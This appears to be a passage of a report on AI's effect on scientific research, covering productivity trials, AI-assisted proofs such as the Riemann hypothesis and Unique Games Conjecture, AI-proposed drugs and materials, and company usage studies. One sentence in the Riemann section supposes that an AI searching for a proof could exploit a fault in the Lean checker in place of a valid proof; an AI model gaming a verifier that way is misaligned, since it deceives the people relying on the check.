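Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. One problem asks for a quantity in a model of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. The expected solution is to adapt the equations from a paper on the five-dimensional version and solve them numerically. This took one of that paper's authors about a day.

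This resembles the old role of computers because a person has already turned a scientific question into a calculation with one correct answer, as John Kendrew and Max Perutz did when they gave the EDSAC computer their X-ray measurements. They also needed someone to write out every step, whereas the AI agent finds the method and writes the program itself.

Physicists spend much of their effort before that point, constructing theories, choosing questions about them and turning those questions into calculations. When a calculation proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents are poor at this, and that agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find dull. They did not measure either weakness, but their impressions fit the fact that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough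 in theoretical physics.

The one problem that no agent solved also fits. The agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, which is closer to forming a hypothesis than to calculating. However, solving it also depended on an unusual reading of the question, so the failure is only weak evidence.

### Laboratory work and research speed

Benchmarks on a computer leave out the physical work of an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that good written advice is a poor substitute for practice at the bench. AI may still help trained biologists, who know which questions to ask and already have the manual skills.

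The best-known trial of AI's effect on working speed was in software development. The research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR reported that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Their misjudgement is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask scientists how much time AI saves them.

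METR's later data suggest a speedup instead. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new participants, the saving was about 4 percent. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. This unwillingness is also making fair trials harder to run.

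*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) provides no usable evidence of how AI affects working scientists, although older articles still cite it. It claimed that researchers at a large materials laboratory discovered 44 percent more materials with AI. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where its author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or the findings. A real trial of this kind would be very valuable because it would come close to the comparison of two laboratories that could best separate the delegation argument from the bottleneck argument.

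### Where AI does best, and how quickly results date

AI compares best with specialists when someone else has chosen the question and the answer can be scored clearly. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the second condition by hiding the scoring rule on four of their tasks. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the multiplier fell by roughly half for both models, as one would expect if working without a clear score is harder for AI in general.

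Such results go out of date quickly. Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on these tasks, and the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Anyone who had tested only Opus 4.5 would have concluded that AI was far worse than experts at choosing experiments. Opus 4.5 was also one of the leading models in *SciPredict*, so its low scores there may no longer describe what AI can do.

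Other abilities are improving more slowly. Even in *TasteVal*, the quality of the models' final results, as opposed to how quickly they reached a given score, has doubled only every 14.6 months. In Vivalt's study, the newer model was only slightly more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0213 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.0226 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same questions. Perhaps a study's plan contains limited information about its result, in which case better models will not remove the need for the trial.

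The tests most like real research are the slowest to run. Si and colleagues gave people three months to carry out each idea, then had reviewers judge the papers. By the time they published, the model that produced the ideas was no longer current. Their result is still a good reason not to trust judgments of an idea made before anyone has tried it, but only new experiments could show whether current models' ideas do better in practice.

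## Reported discoveries in mathematics, biology and chemistry

Between May and November 2026, AI produced proofs of several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Its most prominent results in biology and chemistry from 2025 and 2026 are more modest. They include drugs that worked on cells in a dish, a set of genes with no known function and a material that may not have been new. The gap probably exists in large part because a program can check a proof in hours or days, whereas showing that a drug works requires a laboratory.

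### The four colour theorem

The clearest example of the older way of using computers in mathematics is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map. They assumed that some maps need five colours, took the smallest such map and looked for a contradiction.

1. Any such map must contain at least one arrangement of neighbouring regions from a certain list. Appel and Haken worked out this long list largely by hand.
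2. For each arrangement, a computer checked that one could shrink it, colour the smaller map with four colours and then extend that colouring to the original map.
3. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain anything on the list. Since it must contain something on the list, no such map exists.

Alfred Kempe had tried the same strategy in 1879 with a very short list, and Percy Heawood found the gap in his argument eleven years later. Appel and Haken's computer took about 1,200 hours to carry out step 2. People had chosen the question, the strategy and the list, so the computer only ran a test they had specified.

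### The Unique Games Conjecture

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than he had thought possible, which was AI's first well-known result of the year. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used existing tools that nobody had applied to this problem. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

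The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture went further. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. In some puzzles nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others almost none can. The conjecture is that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

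If the conjecture is true, many familiar approximations are the best available. For example, a method from the 1990s splits a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is always at least 87.8 percent of the maximum possible. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, as one of 372 results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. People had posed the question, but the model seems to have found the proof by itself.

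The best early evidence that the idea was new comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. Proofs in her field often encode an answer as a much longer string, so that reading a few symbols at random exposes a wrong answer. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her messages from the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike the ones specialists normally use. She also called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, which makes her praise more credible.

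Ross King considered machines inventing their own concepts an unsolved problem. The new code looks like an example of a machine doing this, although people still chose the question.

People might soon have proved the same theorem without AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how rumours of the AI proof began to reach specialists on September 11 and three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. AI speeds up a field only by the extra time people would have needed to reach the same result, and nobody knows how long that would have been in this case.

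### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million predicts about 78,627 primes. The true count is 78,498, so the prediction is off by about 130. In effect, Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the error in counting primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Formally, the hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line.

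In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked the company's model, Claude, to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. By October, AI had also proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only distances of 1/2 or more. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

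Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. Torres's *No. 035* (2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report by Konstantin Kakaes that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started from an easier setting and steered the search towards a setting where he might combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The idea was therefore joint, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

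He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that states each step of an argument precisely enough for a program to check. There was no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

1. **The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis.** Experts had already examined the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
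2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file.
3. **The code proves that statement, not a similar one.** Two independent tools compared them.
4. **The proof doesn't exploit a fault in Lean.** Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check matters because faults in Lean have in the past let people prove that 0 = 1 (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). An AI system searching hard for a proof could find such a fault instead of a valid proof.

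One day is very fast for a result of this size. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts took until about 2006 to confirm it.

AI also seems to speed up the checking of ordinary written proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that sets out a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

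### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can't settle who deserves credit for a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof showed that a smooth flow acted on by a smooth outside force can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours about the proof's origins and said that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof. In November they announced a stronger result, also obtained with heavy use of AI, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force.

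The checker also verifies only the formal proof. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, readers could be certain that the theorem is true and still learn a faulty explanation of why from the written proof.

Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three of Alpöge's AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The first, on a simpler set of fluid equations, had a readable proof. The new Navier–Stokes proof was readable in principle but needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof existed only as code. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out its ideas for themselves.

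Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for the real aim, human understanding. By that standard, the bottleneck in mathematics has moved to interpreting results, and a forecast that counts theorems will overstate progress. But this may do little to slow the supply of theorems, because once a checker has accepted a result, people and AI systems can use it in the next proof without knowing why it is true.

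### Finite simple groups and elliptic curves

In some cases people had already supplied the idea. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, much as primes are for whole numbers. Mathematicians classified them in a proof of about 15,000 pages, which few people could claim to have checked in full. The company Axiom Math (October 2026) announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

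Georges Gonthier and his colleagues had taken six years, finishing in 2012, to do the same for a single important theorem within the classification. A proof checker is fast only once someone has translated the argument into its language. That translation used to be the laborious part of checking, and with AI it takes far less work.

The elliptic-curve records are a different case, because checking was already easy. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

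y² = x³ − 2

One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions. The rank of a curve is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, and this curve has rank 1.

Quanta Magazine (November 2026) reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. Anyone can confirm such a record with a short calculation, given the curve and its 32 independent solutions. This easy checking let people and AI progress quickly, but they extended a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006 and did not find a new one. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit.

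Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known answer to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. One of the mathematicians said that an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of these results.

### Drugs from Co-Scientist and Robin

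In February 2025 Google announced Co-Scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University used it to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. People chose the disease and told the system to look at chemical changes that switch genes on and off. Co-Scientist proposed three kinds of drug target. Peltz's group tested drugs aimed at these targets on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue, and the drugs for two of the three reduced scarring. Peltz had also picked two targets himself, and drugs aimed at those did not work.

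With so few drugs, the result of the comparison with Peltz could easily be luck. The proposals may not have been very original either. New Scientist quoted Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, as saying that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. An approved drug with known effects is more likely to work, so the system might have a high success rate without finding much that is new.

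Another test of Co-Scientist concerned pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how the DNA infects so many species. Before publishing their answer, they put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days, it produced the same explanation and ranked it first among its hypotheses: the DNA travels in shells that attach to the tails of different viruses. It later emerged that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group, which contained an important part of the answer. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had been published, but separately.

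Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the Imperial group's several years is misleading, because the group spent much of that time on experiments. If Co-Scientist had answered first, someone would still have had to run those experiments to test its answer. The group could check the answer immediately only because it already had the results.

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, handled more stages of research. People asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and proposed a test for this and a list of drugs. People ran the test, and Robin analysed the data. A compound from the first round worked, so Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and then a second round of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan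 already use to treat glaucoma.

In 2025, FutureHouse went from the idea to a paper in about two and a half months, which is quick for biology. Robin's proposed drug, ripasudil, helped cells in a dish clear debris. Researchers had already studied related drugs for macular degeneration. Only a trial could show whether ripasudil preserves patients' sight, and that would take time because the disease progresses over years.

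### A gene system without a known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that nobody yet knew what the system does.

The history of CRISPR itself suggests how long that might take. Japanese researchers noticed its odd repeated sequences in 1987. Twenty years later, an experiment on bacteria used to make yoghurt showed that the system protects them from viruses. Biologists have much better tools today, but they still have to grow cells, remove or add genes and see what changes.

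Anthropic's discovery also led to a dispute over priority. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times (September 2026) that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

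If Mestre is right that the findings are the same, a human team reached them first without 950 agents. The agents may still have saved a great deal of time, but specialists could evidently do the search without them.

### A material that chemists may already have known

Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with requested properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to design materials with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators in Shenzhen made one of the proposed materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent below the target.

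The measurement held up better than the claim that the compound was new. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that chemists had reported the compound in 1972 and that MatterGen's training data already contained it. The model had given tantalum and chromium separate places in the crystal, but in the real material they share places at random. Critics of the A-Lab made the same objection to many of its supposedly new materials. A laboratory test can show that a material has roughly the right property, but someone who knows the older literature has to judge whether the material is new.

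### How the cost of checking affects the pace

The table runs roughly from the cheapest checking to the most expensive, with the 1976 proof first for comparison.

| Result | Who chose the question | Who had the idea | Who designed the test | How long checking took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | People | People | People | 1,200 hours of computing, then decades of some doubt |
| Elliptic-curve records | People | People, with AI extending the method | People | A short calculation |
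| Riemann hypothesis | People | Alpöge and Claude | People, before the proof existed | About a day |
| Unique Games Conjecture | People | AI | People, before the proof existed | At most two weeks from the paper's date to a Lean certificate |
| Finite simple groups | People | People | People, with AI translating the proof | 24 days |
| MatterGen's material | People | AI | People | A laboratory synthesis, then a dispute over novelty |
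| Co-Scientist's liver drugs | People | AI, within an approach people chose | People | Laboratory experiments; no test in patients |
| Robin's eye drug | People | AI | AI, with people running it | Part of a project of two and a half months; no test in patients |
| CRISPR-like system | People | AI, with a disputed amount of guidance | Nobody yet | Function unknown when reported |

AI contributed all or part of the idea behind the results in both halves of the table. The results near the top were final within weeks, while those at the bottom have not yet had their most important test. The CRISPR-like case shows the same contrast within one project. The agents took 21 hours to finish the part that a computer could do, but the laboratory work had barely begun when CNN reported on the project weeks later.

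Cheap checking makes it affordable to fail. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before the October release. It counted 63 percent of the 372 published results as full solutions, which makes about 234, or one for every 17 problems. That is slightly worse than the success rate of drugs entering clinical trials, about one in 15. But Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, then

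cost per solution = cost per attempt / success rate = ($100 to $1,000) / 0.059 ≈ $1,700 to $17,000

One drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars and take years, so a success rate high enough to solve hundreds of mathematics problems at once still leaves drug development very slow.

Fast checking also shortens the time between attempts. Anthropic's model failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August, and Alpöge and Claude had proved it by November. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that a quantity called the permanent is fundamentally harder to calculate than the determinant. For a two-by-two table of numbers a, b, c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. This change of sign makes the permanent far harder to calculate for large tables. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this conjecture,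 made by Leslie Valiant, as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s. The release of proofs by two companies on the same day suggests that success did not depend on one lucky attempt.

People who extrapolated from the past did not expect this pace. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

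Rapid progress in mathematics follows from both the delegation argument and the bottleneck argument, so we can't use these proofs to decide between them for science as a whole. Proof checkers had existed for decades, and Gonthier used one on the four colour theorem in 2005, but no comparable run of new theorems came until AI began to supply the ideas. So where checking takes little effort, delegation was what had been missing, and the history of computing was a poor guide to AI's pace. AI also supplied ideas in the laboratory cases, but those show no similar change of pace so far.

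### Missing failures and hidden help

Case reports are a biased sample because companies choose what to announce. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI gave a success rate of 45 percent in an earlier announcement, compared with about 9 percent for the October problems, counting partial results. Anthropic described Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August, but that attempt had produced a useful side result. Laboratories have even less reason to publicise AI proposals that failed in vitro. Without a record of those failures, nobody can calculate a success rate for Co-Scientist or Robin.

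Some published results also fail later. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for difficult mathematics. Only 42 percent of the proofs came with a complete Lean certificate. Aaronson wrote in November that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with such a certificate, while several without one had failed. This is further evidence, from within a single field, that checking matters.

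Human help is harder to measure than failure. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, and a prompt can contain much expertise. After the unit distance result in May, the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that people still played a vital role in digesting and improving the proof. Alpöge described his own part in the Riemann proof, but outsiders have no record they could use to judge which of his suggestions were essential. The supply of experts could limit how many more discoveries AI makes if each one needs months of guidance from one of a few experts, but not if each needs only one prompt.

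It is hard to tell from a paper's authorship how much of the work AI did. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI signs its mathematical papers with the company's name, that Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and that Google DeepMind still lists people. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, and actual use is probably higher. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for people and asks them to disclose their use of AI. Forecasters would learn more if papers also disclosed what people did.

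### Other ways in which mathematics is unusual

Mathematics differs from drug discovery in more than how easily results can be checked. Mathematicians keep lists of precisely stated open problems, so nobody has to spend years finding a good question or agreeing on what would count as an answer. Nearly everything needed to attack those problems is already written down, whereas much of a biologist's knowledge consists of practical skill or failures that nobody recorded. AI companies can also train models on enormous numbers of mathematical problems, because a program can mark the answers. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such proofs doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

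If these differences matter as much as checking does, faster laboratory tests would help AI in biology less than the mathematical results suggest. Fields that share only some of the advantages of mathematics would test this better. Software, for example, is easy to check, but people often disagree about what a program should do.

A theorem can also be a major advance in mathematics without changing much outside it. Most mathematicians already assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers had worked out its consequences in advance. OpenAI's October release included a faster way to calculate the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to split signals into frequencies. The new method reduces the number of steps from about n × log n, the best known since the 1960s, to about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. Taken literally, the new formula saves less than one trillionth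 of the steps for a signal with a million values.

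## How scientists use AI, from usage records and surveys

Announced discoveries are a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary laboratory. In the autumn of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a large study of how scientists use their products. All three companies profit if scientists find AI useful, but they also have records of what people typed, which nobody has for the computer users of the 1950s.

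### What scientists ask AI to do

Codreanu and colleagues drew on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of 2,690 specialised models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 American and British scientists. The interactions came from two weeks in April 2026, according to Axios' *Google* (2026). Software filtered out everything that did not look like scientific work. About 360,000 conversations remained, according to a Chinese account of the study, Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). About 42 percent were about quantitative data analysis and modelling, and the next largest group was about writing and presenting results.

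Scientists therefore most often ask AI for help with the kind of work that computers were first used for. Numerical computation, simulation and statistics also led Aldighieri and Malpassi's list of computer uses from 1950 to 1970. But scientists can now leave the choice of method and the programming to the machine.

Specialised models make predictions within one domain, such as the shape of a protein or tomorrow's weather, while language models help with code, general analysis and manuscripts. Codreanu and colleagues call the two kinds complements, and the scientists they surveyed used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. A count of chatbot conversations therefore leaves out much of scientists' use of AI.

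For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists sorted 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 by task and compared each task's share of the sessions with its share of scientists' research time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), give the main figures.

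| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences. They ranked developing ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, and gathering data second. Scientists use Claude less for these two than for any other activity in the table, relative to the time each activity takes. Gathering data often means physical work. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or think AI is weak at it, and that others discuss ideas in sessions classified as another activity.

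The low share for ideas is only weak evidence that AI has little influence on them. One conversation can produce a hypothesis that a laboratory works on for a year, while a single script may take a dozen sessions to debug. Consistent with this, Liao and colleagues report that 68 percent of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

Each task's share of use also depends on the product. Reading and writing make up over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT, while programming is concentrated in Claude Code. Nobody has combined several companies' records to see everything one laboratory does. The classification also contains errors. Anthropic's classifier chose the right task for 69 percent of 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers. The broad categories in the table are more reliable, because their shares barely changed when the economists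 kept only the sessions classified with confidence.

### Which decisions scientists keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 programming sessions, most of them outside science. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew the subject well.

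This division of labour falls between the old use of computers and the AI Scientist. A biologist in 1955 had to decide both what to compute and how. A biologist today leaves the method to AI but usually still decides what to compute, much as Liao and colleagues found for research questions. They also found that scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The other requests are harder to interpret, because a scientist who didn't reply may have checked the answer elsewhere, accepted it unread or given up.

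Early in 2026 many scientists had delegated much less than this. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists conducted that February and March. Of those who responded, 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents.

### Hours saved and hours spent checking

About three quarters of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI saved them time. The average saving was 6.9 hours a week, or about 17 percent of a 40-hour week. Someone who did the same work in 33.1 hours instead of 40 would be about 1.2 times as fast.

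Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Codreanu says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the 6.9 hours saved don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking has 5.2 hours left. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that checking in these fields can mean running a test in a wet laboratory.

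These are the scientists' own estimates, and they could be badly wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them slower, an error larger than the saving that scientists report. Codreanu and colleagues recruited their scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and nearly half of the scientists said they used it every day.

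Even an accurate figure for time saved would not measure discovery, which depends on how scientists use that time. Sina reports that they put nearly 30 percent of it into producing more research, about a fifth into experiments or data collection, and about a fifth into harder problems. A fifth of the 6.9 hours saved is about 1.4 hours. Scientists in many fields already spent nearly eight hours a week on physical experiments and data collection, so this would give them roughly 17 percent more time for that slow stage. The extra time helps where a shortage of labor limits the work, but not where scientists must wait for a process such as cell growth.

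Scientists could gain more from help with work that isn't research. Anthropic's study estimates that teaching, reviewing and similar duties take up 63 percent of researchers' time. Even if AI didn't speed up experiments, using it to halve the time spent on those duties would nearly double the time left for research.

### Why a growing backlog fits both arguments

In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, about 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Physical experiments and data collection were the most common answer to what held scientists back most, named by 24 percent overall and 30 percent in the physical sciences and engineering.

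This is what we would expect from the bottleneck argument. If a lack of ideas had been limiting these laboratories, they would have tested extra ideas right away.

However, a backlog would also be the first visible effect of a real improvement in hypotheses. The following figures are invented.

| Laboratory | New hypotheses per month | Tests per month | Hit rate | Monthly growth in backlog | Confirmed results per month |
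|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| AI adds hypotheses of the same quality | 15 | 10 | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| AI adds hypotheses and improves the choice | 15 | 10 | 20% | 5 | 2 |

The last two laboratories would answer a question about their backlog the same way, although one has doubled its output and the other has gained nothing. Telling them apart would require measuring the hit rate. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering.

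An AI system can supply more hypotheses in the week it arrives, but a laboratory needs years to raise money, hire people and build equipment to test them. The backlog of untested hypotheses should therefore grow at first, even if AI ends up transforming the field. It should later shrink if laboratories expand or AI gets better at discarding weak ideas, and persist if the bottleneck argument is right, but researchers cannot tell which is happening from a single survey.

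Some expansion of laboratory capacity has begun. Sina reports that in July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory that scientists can use remotely. The laboratory is meant to make and study more than 300,000 proteins in four years, about 200 a day. Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory.

The survey also lacks a baseline. Most scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and nobody knows how many would have reported a growing backlog in 2015. Some of today's backlog may be ideas that nobody intends to test. Stanford HAI (2026) points out that scientists are unlikely to pay for an experiment on an AI-generated hypothesis without good reason to expect a result.

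*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) considers an objection to the idea of a lasting backlog. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work on a computer, it should also be better at choosing what to test and judging the results, since both involve reasoning. DeBardeleben, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, answers that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and that a telescope has only so many hours of darkness however good the proposals are. He accepts that simulations could rule out many candidates first, which would leave a shorter backlog of measurements that only an instrument can make.

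### Whether AI steers scientists towards safer questions

More than 60 percent of the surveyed scientists thought AI had widened research agendas and made them more ambitious. Yet nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and fewer than 30 percent said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. Both effects are plausible, because a chatbot makes it easy to borrow a method from another field but is most useful where data are plentiful and answers are easy to check.

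In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes deliberately adapting his questions to the tool. He let Claude look for problems that suited it, which led him to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were correct but of little interest until specialists steered the work towards questions they cared about.

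Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of this kind of narrowing, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI papers was 4.6 percent narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

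The personal advantages are hard to attribute to AI, because productive scientists with large laboratories may also be the first to adopt it. Most of the papers predate chatbots, so they show the effects of machine learning as a method of analysis. Computers used this way also raised output and citations in some fields. The narrowing may have come from the data instead of the algorithm, because these methods need large data sets and scientists who want to use them move to topics where such data exist. If so, language models that can work from a few documents might narrow science less, though the AI-generated research ideas in the experiments described earlier were also less varied than people's.

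### Publication records

Counts of papers suggest that AI has not spread through science faster than the computer did. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), AI's share of scientific output rose from below 1 percent in 2010 to between 5.8 and 8.8 percent, depending on the field, 15 years later. Computers reached about a tenth of a university's papers within a decade of its first installation. The comparison is rough, because the two studies counted papers differently and the computer figure is measured only from when a university acquired a machine.

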